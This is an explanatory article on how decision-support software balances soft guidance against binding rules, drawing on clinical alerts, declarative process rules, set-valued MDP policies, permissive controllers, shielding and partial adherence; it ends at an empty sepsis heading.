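# Soft guidance and mandatory instructions in AI recommendations

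## What a recommendation can ask for, and how binding it can be

Many organisations use software that advises staff as they work. A hospital system may suggest treatments, and a bank's system may suggest the next step in a loan application. These systems differ in how much they leave to the person. Some name a single action, some list several acceptable ones, and some state only a condition that the work as a whole has to meet. If the person disagrees, the system may do nothing, show a warning, or lock the screen. Much of the research on these systems is about whether outcomes get worse when people stay free to choose.

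*Outcome-Oriented Prescriptive Process Monitoring Based on Temporal Logic Patterns* (Donadello, Di Francescomarino and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difficulty with a hip fracture. The patient would normally have anaesthesia, then surgery, then physiotherapy to get the hip moving. But if the patient is also taking amoxicillin, an antibiotic, for a chest infection, surgery has to wait until the infection clears, because in the paper's example general anaesthesia cannot be combined with amoxicillin.

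A next-step recommendation, which names one action to take now, would read "deliver the anaesthesia". This is the usual course, but it is wrong for this patient today. The doctor has to overrule the recommendation without being given an alternative.

An option set is a list of acceptable actions from which the person picks one. Here the list might include giving anaesthesia now, finishing the antibiotic first, or examining the chest again. The list helps only if waiting is one of the options.

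A rule recommendation states a property to keep or avoid, but not how to do so. Two rules from Donadello and colleagues apply to this patient: surgery must eventually follow a diagnosis of hip fracture, and amoxicillin therapy must not coexist with pre-surgery anaesthesia. The doctor can treat the infection, wait, and operate later without breaking either rule.

Because the rule requires surgery only "eventually", at some point before the case closes, a pointless week of delay doesn't violate it. Another, stricter rule in the same example requires pain relief immediately after a report of leg pain following the operation, which is close to an order. Donadello and colleagues treat next-step advice as a special case of a rule, in which one named activity must come directly after the last one. The forms differ by degree in how much discretion they leave, meaning the range of actions a person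 can still choose after the advice arrives.

### Two questions inside the word "soft"

Donadello and colleagues call their recommender softer, meaning that it produces rules while others name actions. Designers of hospital software use "soft" differently. TechTarget, a technology news outlet, quotes a research review that defines a soft stop as an alert the user can get past by entering a reason. A hard stop prevents the action altogether or allows it only if a third party overrides the block. Both alerts can carry the same message, such as "do not combine these drugs".

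"Soft" sometimes describes what a recommendation specifies and sometimes how binding it is. A recommendation is advisory if the user can ignore it, and binding if the software enforces it or the user has a duty to comply. A soft stop is advisory, but refusing it takes a little effort.

What a recommendation asks for and how binding it is can vary independently. *DECLARE* (Pesic, Schonenberg and van der Aalst, 2007) describes a prototype workflow system, which is software that steers staff through a process. All four combinations appear in the paper's running example of hotel stays.

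| | Advisory | Binding |
|---|---|---|
| Next step | A panel beside the work list suggests starting the bill. The receptionist may do something else. | At the start of a stay, "register client data" is the only activity the receptionist can open. |
| Rule | Extra cleaning should lead to a charge if the guest was careless. The receptionist decides. | Every room service order must eventually lead to a bill. |

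If the receptionist is about to close a stay with unbilled extra cleaning, DECLARE displays a warning with the hotel policy behind the rule, a severity level from 1 to 10 and a short message. This rule is not binding, so she can close the stay anyway. When a rule is binding, the software blocks any action that would permanently break it. An unbilled room service order only turns the rule orange on her screen, because the order can still be billed.

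Binding advice can leave very different amounts of choice. The room service rule lets the receptionist bill each order at once or save up five and bill them together, and she can correct the guest's payment details in between. The requirement at the start of the stay is equally mandatory but allows her only one action.

Option sets can also be strict, meaning the person must choose from the list, or lenient, meaning they may choose something else. A drop-down menu of room types is strict, but adding a blank field for "other" makes it lenient.

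Regulators do not always separate what a recommendation asks for from how binding it is. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on which medical software counts as a regulated device, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), contrasts lists of treatment options with a specific "output or directive", although an output can be specific without directing anyone. The FDA now partly recognises this. It does not intend to enforce device requirements merely because software names one option, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software passes the agency's other tests. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* points out that the agency's 2022 text had treated software that selected a single output as a device.

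### Why designers want flexibility, and why they fear it

The main argument for leaving a choice open is that the person on the spot has facts that the software's data lacks. The FDA expects clinicians to combine recommendations with other factors they are aware of. The value of doing so depends on how much the clinician's information overlaps with the software's. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) analyzes this for people with correlation neglect, who treat overlapping evidence as independent and so count it twice. Where the overlap is severe, the AI should decide alone as soon as it is more capable than the human. Where the overlap is moderate, an AI that only matches the human should not decide alone, because the human still does better with AI help than without it. A chest infection that is missing from the software's data is a very clear case of non-overlapping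 information. If the infection is in the data, the argument for the doctor's discretion is weaker.

Some recommended steps are also infeasible. Donadello and colleagues complain that most earlier systems recommend activities without regard to whether anyone can carry them out or afford them. This can affect whether people accept the recommendations. A doctor who has had to overrule the system three times in a morning may stop reading it. Kubrak, Milani and colleagues (2022), in *Prescriptive process monitoring*, review software that recommends interventions while a case is still running, and note that it brings its full benefits only if the interventions are effective and people follow them.

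Someone also has to be responsible for the operation, and it is odd to hold a doctor accountable for a decision if the software blocked every alternative. Designers who want a human to be responsible therefore have a reason to leave that person a choice, whether or not their decision improves the outcome.

Pesic and colleagues say the major drawback of flexible systems is lack of support, which leaves users who are inexperienced or have an exceptional case struggling to choose among many options. Van der Aalst and colleagues (2009) say the systems of their day offered support or flexibility but not both. They favour using rules, with anything possible unless a rule explicitly forbids it.

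Loose rules also allow things nobody wanted. In the hotel example, the guest must be charged at check-out, so a guest who leaves without checking out never triggers the rule, and the software cannot force a payment. Pesic and colleagues accept this as unavoidable because exceptional situations exist whether or not the model allows for them. Inconsistency is a milder problem. One receptionist may bill for cleaning a muddy carpet while another lets it go, and both are following the rules.

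People may also ignore good advice. An override is a person's decision to act against a recommendation, and adherence is the share of recommendations that people follow. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (2025), a systematic review, cites earlier work in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. This range does not by itself show that the freedom to override did harm. The review also cites evidence that many such alerts had little clinical relevance, so a good share of the overrides may have been correct. Blocking overrides can itself cause harm, and the review mentions an alert close to a hard stop that caused clinically important delays in treatment.

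### Three measures of reliability

Whether flexibility costs reliability depends on what one counts as reliable, and researchers count three different things.

Theorists look for a guaranteed worst case. The designer fixes an allowed loss, the largest shortfall from the best achievable result that is acceptable in exchange for leaving choices open. For a single decision, write V* for the value of the best action, V(a) for the value of some action a, and ε for the allowed loss. An action may go on the list only if

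V* − V(a) ≤ ε.

Suppose the best plan gives the hip patient a 90% chance of walking unaided within a year, and the allowed loss is 3 percentage points. Any option that would bring the chance below 87% comes off the list, and the doctor could choose among the rest at random without exceeding the allowed loss. If the model behind these numbers leaves out the chest infection, the 90% is wrong and the guarantee no longer holds.

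A second measure is how closely following the advice agrees with good outcomes in past records, called event logs. An event log holds past cases. A case is one run through the process, such as one patient's treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It is recorded as a time-ordered list of the activities people carried out, where an activity is a type of step, such as triage or giving an antibiotic. Each entry gives at least the activity, the time and an identifier for the case. In a sample log from Donadello and colleagues, case A is that of a 27-year-old man who was registered in the emergency room at 11:15 and triaged at 11:35.

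To test a recommender on such a log, researchers take a finished case and hide everything after some point. They generate advice for that point, then check what the staff did next and how the case ended. The advice scores well if most cases that happened to match it ended well and most that departed from it ended badly.

Nobody in the log saw the advice, so cases that fit it may have gone well for unrelated reasons. Perhaps the patients who had surgery promptly were healthier to begin with. Donadello and colleagues define reliable recommendations as ones that guarantee the desired outcome, but they measured agreement in past records, which is much weaker. They list the lack of tests with real users as their main limitation.

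A hospital manager presumably cares about the results people actually achieve with the advice. This third measure covers both the quality of the advice and how people use it, including whether they catch bad advice or reject good advice. Research on running processes rarely measures this. Kubrak and colleagues examined 37 papers and found that most tested their methods on real or synthetic event logs, not in live use. They cite one attempt at a live test, in which the predictions were rather accurate but the interventions did not bring about the desired outcomes. An intervention can also backfire. For example, calling a customer to prevent a complaint may make one more likely. Such effects would be hard to detect from past records alone, and Kubrak and colleagues conclude that detecting them takes human judgment and repeated live testing.

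### Automation bias

People who are free to reject automated advice may still accept it too readily, a tendency called automation bias. The FDA divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, where someone follows incorrect advice, and errors of omission, where someone fails to act because they weren't prompted to. An option set seems especially prone to causing errors of omission, because a doctor may never consider waiting if it is not on the list.

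With enough automation bias, an advisory recommendation works much like a binding one. *Black Box Warning* (2023) recounts a study of computer-read heart traces in which clinicians accepted wrong diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. In 10% of cases, patients received unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners as a result.

Measuring the bias takes care, because a person who agrees with wrong advice might have made the same mistake without it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI assistance in pathology, describes a method that accounts for this. Researchers record the person's own judgment before showing the advice, then count the cases where the person changes a correct judgment to match a wrong suggestion.

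*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of human-AI collaboration, describes the opposite of automation bias, algorithm aversion, in which people distrust an algorithm even after seeing evidence that it outperforms them, and so ignore correct predictions. The review calls automation bias more dangerous in many cases. Adherence figures are not enough to tell which error is occurring, since high adherence is good if the advice is good.

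The strength of automation bias in practice is disputed. The FDA holds that the bias increases when a situation requires urgent action, while *Stuck on Suggestions* describes the research on time pressure as ambiguous and possibly dependent on the task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the bias's size and persistence appear to vary with the task, the interface and accountability. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. In all four that did not, domain experts did tasks from their own field. Many of the others paid online workers to judge matters in which they had no stake or knowledge, such as whether a criminal would reoffend, and the survey suggests that these participants had little incentive to check the advice. Figures from online experiments may therefore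 not apply directly to a hospital ward. Professionals can still show the bias, since the people who accepted the wrong heart-trace readings were clinicians.

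## Theory: what it costs to leave a choice open

Treating a hip fracture takes many decisions over several months, and allowing more options for one decision can limit how many a designer can allow for the others. Theorists usually study such problems with a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of a series of decisions whose results depend partly on chance.

### Markov decision processes

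The model consists of states, actions and rewards. A state describes the situation at one moment, such as how depressed a patient is and how many treatments they have already tried. Each state offers some actions, such as the drugs a doctor could prescribe next. An action earns a reward, a number for how good the immediate result is, and leads to a new state with some probability. One drug might give a patient a 30% chance of recovery and a 70% chance of staying ill and moving on to the next treatment.

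"Markov" refers to the assumption that the current state contains everything about the past that affects the future. If the state records only a depression score, the model treats two patients with the same score as identical, even if one of them reacted badly to a drug last month.

A policy assigns an action to each state. Its value is the total reward it earns on average from a given state onwards. Later rewards may count for less, so the model multiplies them by a discount factor γ, a number no greater than 1, once for each step of delay. The highest achievable value from state s, written V*(s), satisfies

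V*(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) V*(s′) ].

Here R(s, a) is the average immediate reward for action a, T(s, a, s′) is the probability that the action leads to state s′, and the sum runs over all possible next states. The best action has the highest total of immediate reward and expected future value, assuming every later decision is also the best one.

Solving this equation gives a policy with one best action per state, which is the recommended next step. *Non-Deterministic Policies in Markovian Decision Processes* (Milani Fard and Pineau, 2011) argues that doctors are unlikely to accept such a policy because it leaves little room for their input.

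### A set of permitted actions in each state

Their alternative is a non-deterministic policy, written Π, which gives each state a set of permitted actions, called its option set. Nothing about the policy is random, though the name may suggest otherwise. Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020) call it a "set-valued policy" in *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making*.

To guarantee a result without knowing how the user will choose, Milani Fard and Pineau assume the worst. The value of taking action a in state s becomes

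Q^Π(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) min over a′ in Π(s′) of Q^Π(s′, a′),

and the value of the state itself, V^Π(s), is the lowest Q^Π(s, a) among the actions permitted there. The equation for V* takes a maximum over all actions, and this one takes a minimum over the permitted ones. Standard software can compute it, because finding the worst permitted choices is the same problem as finding the best ones with the sign of every reward reversed.

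The policy is acceptable if, in every state,

V^Π(s) ≥ (1 − ε) V*(s).

The allowed loss ε is now a share of the best value, whereas the hip example used a fixed number of percentage points. If the best value is 100 and ε is 5%, a user who makes the worst permitted choice every time must still get at least 95.

The guarantee assumes a strict set. If the user can leave the list, the calculation does not cover what happens next.

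### How one choice uses up another

Suppose someone makes two decisions in a row, with no discounting. The first earns 50 or 47, and the second earns 50 or 47.6. The best total is 100, and the allowed loss is 5%.

| Choices left open | Worst total | At least 95? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | Yes |
| First decision only | 47 + 50 = 97 | Yes |
| Second decision only | 50 + 47.6 = 97.6 | Yes |
| Both decisions | 47 + 47.6 = 94.6 | No |

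The designer can lose at most 5 points over the whole process. Permitting the 47-point option uses 3 of them and permitting the 47.6-point option uses 2.4, so the designer can permit either but not both. The condition must also hold for the second decision alone, and it does, since 47.6 is above 95% of 50. Allowing more freedom at one step leaves less for the others, so a designer can't tell whether an option is acceptable by looking at its step alone.

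This rules out simply permitting every action that would stay within 5% if all later decisions were optimal. The 47 passes that test, because 47 + 50 is 97. The 47.6 passes too, but a user who picks both ends up with 94.6. Tang and colleagues tried this shortcut on a simulated grid where a character crosses a frozen lake. When the allowed loss was below 4%, the shortcut exceeded it while offering only slightly more options than their own method.

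A more cautious rule assumes that the user's later choices will lose the full allowed fraction of value, ε. It keeps an action on the list only if the action's immediate reward, plus (1 − ε) times the best expected future value, is at least (1 − ε)V*(s). In the example, it keeps the action with a reward of 47.6 and removes the one with 47, because 47 + 47.5 = 94.5, which is below the threshold. This rule always keeps the loss within the limit, but it can be far too strict. If the only reward is for survival at the end of treatment, earlier steps have no immediate reward, and at those steps the rule permits only actions exactly as good as the best one. On the frozen lake, it found no alternatives.

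Tang and colleagues' own method calculates the worst case from the options that remain open later. If a process never returns to an earlier state and has no negative rewards, exactly one such policy exists, and a designer can build it by working backwards from the end. In the example, this leaves the choice open at the second decision, and too little of the allowed loss remains to leave it open at the first. If a process has loops, there may be no such policy. In simulations with loops, the method sometimes did not converge when the allowed loss was large or distant rewards counted heavily.

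Working backwards favours late choices, but a user might care more about an early one. Milani Fard and Pineau instead search for the policy that permits the most actions in total, so the two policies with one open choice tie. Three options at one step and one at the next also count the same as two at each. Adding up the logarithms of the set sizes would favour the even split. They mention this variant but use the plain count because it is easier to compute.

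Even so, the search time can grow exponentially with the number of state-action pairs. Adding an option can never improve the worst case, because the old worst choice is still available. So once a policy breaks the limit, the search can skip every larger policy that contains it.

### Two medical applications

Milani Fard and Pineau applied their method to data from a randomised trial of depression treatments with more than 4,000 patients. Patients went through up to four treatment steps, and the trial included 19 treatments. The state combined the treatment step with the patient's score on a symptom scale, which was grouped into four bands. The reward was 1 for remission and 0 otherwise, so a policy's value is in effect the chance of remission. The numbers of treatments permitted at the second step were as follows.

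| Symptom score | No loss allowed | 1% | 1.5% | 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 9 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 9 to 11 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 12 to 15 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 16 to 27 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

If the best plan gives a 50% chance of remission, a 2% loss means that the worst combination of permitted choices still gives 49%. Allowing this small loss gives doctors between two and four options instead of one. Milani Fard and Pineau suggest showing doctors the lists of options for every allowed loss, so that they can use the short lists when relying on the system and the long ones when relying on their own judgement.

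The 49% guarantee applies to the model, though, and the model is based on limited data. It has 304 combinations of state and treatment. Even if 4,000 patients had each gone through all four steps, there would be about 50 patients per combination on average, far too few to detect a difference of one percentage point. A treatment could easily be on or off the list by chance. Milani Fard and Pineau recognise this uncertainty and leave it to future work, but they suggest that option sets could also help with it by including every treatment that might be best given the data.

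Tang and colleagues used a larger and messier dataset, the hospital records of 20,940 intensive-care patients with sepsis, of whom 2,883 died. They grouped the patients' measurements, taken at four-hour intervals, into 750 health states. The 25 actions combined five levels of intravenous fluid with five levels of vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). The reward was 100 if a patient survived and −100 if the patient died in hospital. With an allowed loss of 5%, half of the states still had more than one option.

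Tang and colleagues tested these option sets only on past cases, using two statistical methods to estimate how patients would have fared if doctors had chosen from them. The best single-action policy scored 91.6 on one method and 92.2 on the other, while the option sets scored 84.3 and 89.7. The patients' actual treatment scored 73.1. The sets therefore lost about 8% and 3% compared with the best policy. The 8% loss exceeds the allowed 5%, even though the calculation spread choices across each set instead of always taking the worst option. Tang and colleagues consider the match close, given the noise in the data. Their proof does not cover processes in which a patient can return to an earlier health state, as sepsis patients can.

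Sicker patients had fewer options on average. Tang and colleagues suggest this is because the choice of treatment matters less when a patient is stable. Another reason may be that they defined the allowed loss as a share of the best treatment's value. They chose a share over a fixed amount because a margin that is harmless for a healthy patient could be devastating for a sick one. On their scale, ignoring discounting, a 95% chance of survival is worth 90 points, so an allowed loss of 5% is 4.5 points, or 2.25 percentage points of survival. A 60% chance of survival is worth 20 points, so the same 5% is 1 point, or half a percentage point of survival. An alternative treatment therefore has to be much closer to the best one to be included in a sick patient's list. Below an even chance of survival, the value is negative and the condition no longer makes sense, so the method assumes the best action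 instead.

In a few cases the method treated very high doses of both fluid and vasopressors as nearly equivalent to no treatment. Tang and colleagues think these patients may be so ill that their outcomes are similar either way. Alternatively, the 750 states may group together patients who need opposite treatments. A doctor at the bedside could perhaps tell these patients apart, but might also be unsure how to interpret a list that includes both options.

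### Paying for each forbidden action

Engineers have studied the same trade-off under the name "permissive controller synthesis". A controller is whatever decides what a machine does next. In *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* (2015), Dräger, Forejt and colleagues start with a property the designer requires, such as "the robot arrives within five moves on average". They attach a penalty to each action the policy forbids, then look for the policy with the lowest total penalty that still guarantees the property. The guarantee holds whichever permitted actions the controller takes and however its surroundings behave.

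In the running example, a robot moves between four locations while a second robot may block its way east. Going south and then east takes 3.5 moves on average, and going east and then south takes up to 5. With a limit of five moves, the policy can leave both routes open. It only has to forbid turning back north after going south, which incurs a penalty of 1. If the designer relaxes the limit to 16 moves, the policy can allow turning back too, and the penalty falls to zero.

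Penalties let the designer specify which options are most important to keep open, whereas a plain count treats all options equally. For an Android app that tracks stock prices, Dräger and colleagues set higher penalties for forbidding the two most efficient data sources. The resulting policy always left at least two sources available, in case one failed, while keeping the total expected response time within a limit.

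Sometimes restrictions matter for only one decision. In a model of an investor in a hostile market, Dräger and colleagues required 90% of the maximum expected profit. The resulting policy made the investor buy shares immediately but left every later decision open, because nearly all the risk was in that first move.

Dräger and colleagues prove that finding the most permissive policy is at least as hard as the knapsack problem, in which someone has to pack the most valuable items without exceeding a weight limit. The two-decision example resembles this problem, with options as the items and the allowed loss as the weight limit. For the larger of two investor models, with about 21,600 states, finding the best single policy took 2.2 seconds and finding the most permissive one took 209 seconds. The software can stop early, and the policy then still guarantees the property but may forbid more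 than it needs to.

A design can also be better mathematically but seem strange to people. Suppose one action earns 1, another earns 0, and the average has to be at least 0.5. A fixed list must always forbid the poor action. A list that changes at random could forbid it only half the time and still meet the target, so it is more permissive. This might suit a machine, but a doctor whose options changed at random would probably stop trusting the system.

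### Shields that block only unsafe actions

A designer can also give up on near-optimal results and rule out only disasters. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) develops this idea for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a policy by trial and error. The designer computes the shield, a separate piece of software, in advance from a safety rule and a rough model of the surroundings. The shield can come before the learner and supply a list of safe actions, which amounts to a strict option set. It can instead come after the learner and replace only unsafe actions, much like a hard stop that also supplies an alternative.

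A safety rule states that something bad never happens, for example that the level in a water tank never falls below one litre. The shield often has to act well before the rule would be broken. In an example from Alshiekh and colleagues, a car heading for a cliff has to brake long before it reaches the edge. The shield therefore also forbids any action after which the car might be unable to avoid the fall, but otherwise it interferes as little as possible.

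A shield leaves far more discretion than a 5% allowed loss, but it guarantees much less, because it rules out unsafe actions without ensuring a good result. A car that stays parked all day would satisfy a shield against driving off a cliff. For the hip patient, a shield could block anaesthesia during the amoxicillin course, but it would not prevent a pointless week of delay. It can also block actions that would have been fine, because the rough model has to allow for everything the real surroundings might do.

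No finite delay breaks the rule that surgery must eventually follow a diagnosis, so an ordinary shield never has a particular action to block. *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) extends shielding to such rules. Its method applies to programs that choose among actions with certain probabilities. It shifts those probabilities towards actions that make progress, and a setting controls how strongly it does so. For example, an operator can keep the setting low while a robot has a full battery and can get on with its work, then raise it when the battery runs low and the robot has to reach its charger.

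Anand and colleagues prove that a weak enough setting keeps the average reward arbitrarily close to what the program would earn without a shield, provided that the robot can get from any relevant state to any other. A rule with no deadline can therefore reduce the long-run average reward by almost nothing. But hospitals have deadlines, and software can't reweight a doctor's intentions. A reminder that becomes more insistent over time is perhaps the nearest equivalent.

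### Advice that people follow only sometimes

All these guarantees assume that the user stays within the permitted actions. If the advice is optional, users will sometimes do what they did before. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) shows that when they do, recommending the best policy can cause harm.

In this model, the user follows the advice with probability θ at each step and otherwise reverts to an existing habit, called the baseline policy. The result can be worse than either always following the advice or always following the habit.

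Their example is an abstract five-state process, and they suggest thinking of one state as a newly introduced treatment. Suppose a doctor usually prescribes an established treatment, which is worth 0.5 in total. The new treatment is worth 0.55, but only with the right follow-up. She is not used to prescribing it, and her habits lead to the wrong follow-up, which lowers the total to −0.45. The software recommends the new treatment and the right follow-up, which is the best policy if she always complies.

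Now suppose she follows each recommendation half the time. In half of all cases she keeps to the established treatment and gets 0.5. In a quarter she follows both recommendations and gets 0.55. In the remaining quarter she starts the new treatment, then falls back on habit and gets −0.45. The average is 0.275, barely more than half of what she achieved with no advice. For any adherence θ, the average is

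0.5 + θ(θ − 0.95).

The advice does harm at every adherence level between 0 and 95%. The software should recommend the established treatment unless the designer expects her to follow more than 95% of recommendations.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that, for any adherence rate strictly between 0 and 100%, recommending the best policy can in some processes leave people worse off than no advice by an arbitrarily large amount. These are constructed cases, and the losses in their simulations were smaller. In a model of machine maintenance where workers would otherwise never repair anything, advice that didn't account for partial adherence lost up to 13% of the achievable return. In a stylised health model, the loss was up to 6.5% if doctors habitually gave a low dose and almost zero if they habitually gave a high one. The loss depends on what people do when they ignore the advice, which adherence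 figures alone do not show.

The designer can fix this by including the habit in the calculation. They replace each action's consequences with a mixture, in which the action happens with probability θ and the habitual action happens otherwise, and then solve the new process as usual. The resulting advice never does worse than the habit alone, and its results never get worse as adherence rises. If the designer knows only a range for θ, designing for the lowest plausible value gives the best worst-case result. θ is hard to estimate because when the advice and the habit agree, nobody can tell whether the user followed the advice.

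The problem arises when recommendations depend on one another. If patients arrive independently and each needs only one decision, partial adherence lowers the benefit but does not change which advice is best. In longer processes, a designer may do better avoiding plans that go badly wrong when someone abandons them halfway. Similarly, a lenient option set could keep its worst-case guarantee if the designer counted the user's habitual actions as permitted, since the user will sometimes take them anyway. In the example, this would remove the new treatment from the set.

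### What the worst case leaves out

In this model, departing from the advice can also help. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet change the example so that the doctor's habitual follow-up is better than the recommended one. At 50% adherence the average is then 0.775, higher than the advice or the habit achieves alone. This can happen only if neither is optimal in the model, so occasional departures from optimal advice cannot raise the average.

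Discretion can't improve on a perfectly computed policy if the user sees only the states in the model, because V* is the best value achievable with that information. A user who sees more may do better, which is one of the reasons Milani Fard and Pineau give for offering a choice.

Suppose treatment A cures 70% of patients and treatment B cures 68%. With an allowed loss of 3%, the software lists both, because 97% of 70% is 67.9%. Now suppose that one patient in five has a condition that the software does not record, and that A cures 40% of these patients and B cures 80%. Given the overall rates, A must cure 77.5% of the other patients and B must cure 65%. A doctor who recognises the condition and gives B only to patients who have it cures 78% overall, which is 8 percentage points above the model's supposed optimum. Worst-case analysis of the option set does not include this gain. In Milani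 Fard and Pineau's web-navigation experiment, people who received hints from an option set did better on most of the tasks than either people alone or the computer alone.

Unrecorded facts can also push the cure rate below the guaranteed minimum. A doctor who misreads the condition, and gives A to the patients who have it and B to everyone else, cures only 60%, compared with the guaranteed 67.9%, even though she chose only treatments on the list. The worst-case calculation covers users who choose at random or choose badly given what the model records, but not users whose choices depend on something the model leaves out. The value of leaving the choice open therefore depends on how well doctors recognise the condition, and the model contains no information about that.

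## How a recommender can state rules instead of next steps

A designer needs a model of what each action does in each state to calculate an option set, but Donadello and colleagues need only records of past cases and their outcomes. Their software finds rules that separate the cases that ended well from those that ended badly, then compares an unfinished case with those rules. Each recommendation pairs a rule with a short instruction, such as "it should not be violated".

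### Listing paths or stating rules

The idea comes from a long-running disagreement about how to describe work to a computer. An imperative model is a kind of flowchart that contains every permitted path from start to finish. Pesic and van der Aalst, in *A Declarative Approach for Flexible Business Processes Management*, object that these models "strictly prescribe how to work". A declarative model contains only rules. Di Ciccio and Montali (2022) explain in *Declarative Process Specifications* that the people doing the work can vary it however they like as long as they don't break a rule.

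*Declarative workflows* (van der Aalst, Pesic and Schonenberg, 2009) gives the example of a first-aid department that treats suspected fractures. A specialist must examine the patient first. An X-ray must come before a cast, surgery or fixation of the bone. Every patient gets at least one of four treatments, and nobody gets both a cast and fixation. No rule covers medication, so the specialist can give it at any time and as often as needed.

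A flowchart of the same process would have to show who chooses between a cast and fixation, when they choose, and how often staff may repeat each treatment. The declarative model leaves all of this open until a doctor applies a cast, which rules out fixation from then on.

One of the fracture rules is advisory: rehabilitation should follow surgery, although a young and mobile patient may not need it. Van der Aalst and colleagues suggest checking the records afterwards. If staff skipped rehabilitation after 90% of operations, the hospital might want to drop the rule or make it binding.

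Rules suit some work badly. If the steps must happen in a fixed order, it is easier to write down the order. A model with many interacting rules can also become hard to read.

Rules can be as strict as a flowchart. *From Sound Workflow Nets to LTLf Declarative Specifications by Casting Three Spells* (Barbaro, Varricchione and colleagues, 2025) shows how to turn a large class of flowcharts into rules that allow exactly the same paths. The method needs only three types of rule: an activity happens at most once, a certain activity ends the case, and an activity can happen only if another has happened since its last occurrence. The freedom a declarative model leaves therefore depends on which rules it contains.

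### Four rules in temporal logic

Donadello and colleagues write their rules in Declare, the rule language of a workflow system also called Declare. The language provides templates with blanks for activity names. Each template stands for a formula in linear temporal logic, a logic for statements about the order of events. The formula applies to a trace, the ordered list of activities in one case.

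In these formulas, X means "at the next step", F means "now or at some later step", and G means "at every step from now on". U means "until", ¬ means "not", ∨ means "or", and → means "if … then".

| Rule | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Response | G(a → F b) | After every a, b must happen sooner or later. |
| Chain response | G(a → X b) | After every a, b must happen at the very next step. |
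| Precedence | (¬b U a) ∨ G(¬b) | b cannot happen until a has happened. |
| Not co-existence | F a → ¬F b | If a happens, b cannot. |

For the hip patient, "surgery must eventually follow diagnosis" is a response rule, and giving pain relief immediately after a report of leg pain is a chain response. The X-ray rule for fractures is a precedence rule.

Donadello and colleagues call the not co-existence template "not responded existence", but *Time to Reason* (2026) describes the same formula as meaning that two activities cannot both occur in the sequence, regardless of order. If "amoxicillin therapy cannot coexist with pre-surgery anaesthesia" is a rule of this type, then one dose of amoxicillin rules out anaesthesia for the rest of the case, even after the infection has cleared. A doctor would surely read the sentence as "not at the same time", but the template can't express that because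 the logic treats each activity as a single point in a list and doesn't record when a course of treatment ends.

### Rules in an unfinished case

Once a case has closed, each rule is either satisfied or violated. While the case is still open, a rule can be in one of four states:

- **Satisfied:** the rule holds, and nothing that happens later can break it.
- **Violated:** someone has broken the rule, and nothing that happens later can repair it.
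- **Possibly satisfied:** the rule holds now, but a later step could break it.
- **Possibly violated:** the rule does not hold now, but a later step could repair it.

Donadello and colleagues illustrate this with the trace a, b, c, a, b, c, c, a, b. The table applies several rules to it.

| Rule | If the case is still open | If the case has closed |
|---|---|---|
| Response: b after a | Possibly satisfied | Satisfied |
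| Response: c after b | Possibly violated | Violated |
| Chain response: a directly after c | Violated | Violated |
| Not co-existence: a and b | Violated | Violated |

Every a in the trace has a b after it, so the first response rule holds for now. Another a would make it possibly violated until the next b. The last b has no c after it yet, so "c after b" is possibly violated until a c occurs. A response rule can switch between these two provisional states any number of times, and its final state is known only when the case ends. A chain response rule can fail much earlier. The sixth and seventh steps are both c, so the sixth has no a directly after it, and no later step can change that.

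De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues (2020), in *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces*, work out each rule's state from its formula. They translate the rule into a diagram of the situations a case can be in, then check which situations the case can still reach. If the rule holds in all the situations the case can still reach, it is permanently satisfied.

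De Giacomo and colleagues' results differ from Donadello and colleagues' in one respect. Once a has happened, nobody can break the rule that a must precede b, so De Giacomo and colleagues count the rule as permanently satisfied. Donadello and colleagues keep it at "possibly satisfied" until the case closes. Their software could therefore warn a doctor not to break a rule that can no longer be broken. The warning is harmless in itself, but it adds a useless item to the list.

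### From past cases to advice

The software first generates every rule it might use, from four templates for single activities, such as "a happens exactly once", and 14 for pairs. With 10 activities, this gives 4 × 10 + 14 × 100 = 1,440 rules. Most are irrelevant, so it leaves out rare activities, ranks the remaining rules by how much information each gives about the outcome, and keeps only the best.

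It then records whether each past case satisfied each remaining rule. If *a* never happens in a case, that case automatically satisfies "*b* after *a*". The rule can therefore appear to be linked to good outcomes partly because of cases where it never applied.

A training program uses these results to build a decision tree, which sorts cases by testing one rule at a time. Cases that satisfy the rule go down one branch and the rest go down the other. The program picks the rule that best separates good outcomes from bad ones, then repeats this within each branch. A complete path through the tree gives a list of rules, each marked "satisfied" or "violated", and the outcome of most cases on that path.

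When a user asks for advice on an unfinished case, the software looks only at paths where most cases ended well. It gives each path a score:

score = λ₁ × fit + λ₂ × purity + λ₃ × frequency.

Fit measures how well the unfinished case matches the path so far. Each rule on the path scores 1 if its present state agrees with the path, even provisionally, 0.5 if it disagrees but could still change, and 0 if it disagrees permanently. Fit is the average of these scores. Purity is 1 if every past case on the path ended well, and lower if the outcomes were mixed. Frequency is the share of all good cases that followed this path. The weights λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ add up to 1, and the software chooses them by testing different values on past cases.

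The software takes the path with the highest score and compares each of its rules with the current case.

| State of the rule now | Path has it satisfied | Path has it violated |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | No action needed | The case cannot be recovered |
| Violated | The case cannot be recovered | No action needed |
| Possibly satisfied | "It should not be violated" | "It should become violated" |
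| Possibly violated | "It should become satisfied" | "It should not be satisfied" |

Rules near the top of the tree separate the outcomes best, so the advice about them comes first. A user who can't follow all the advice can start there.

### The sepsis example

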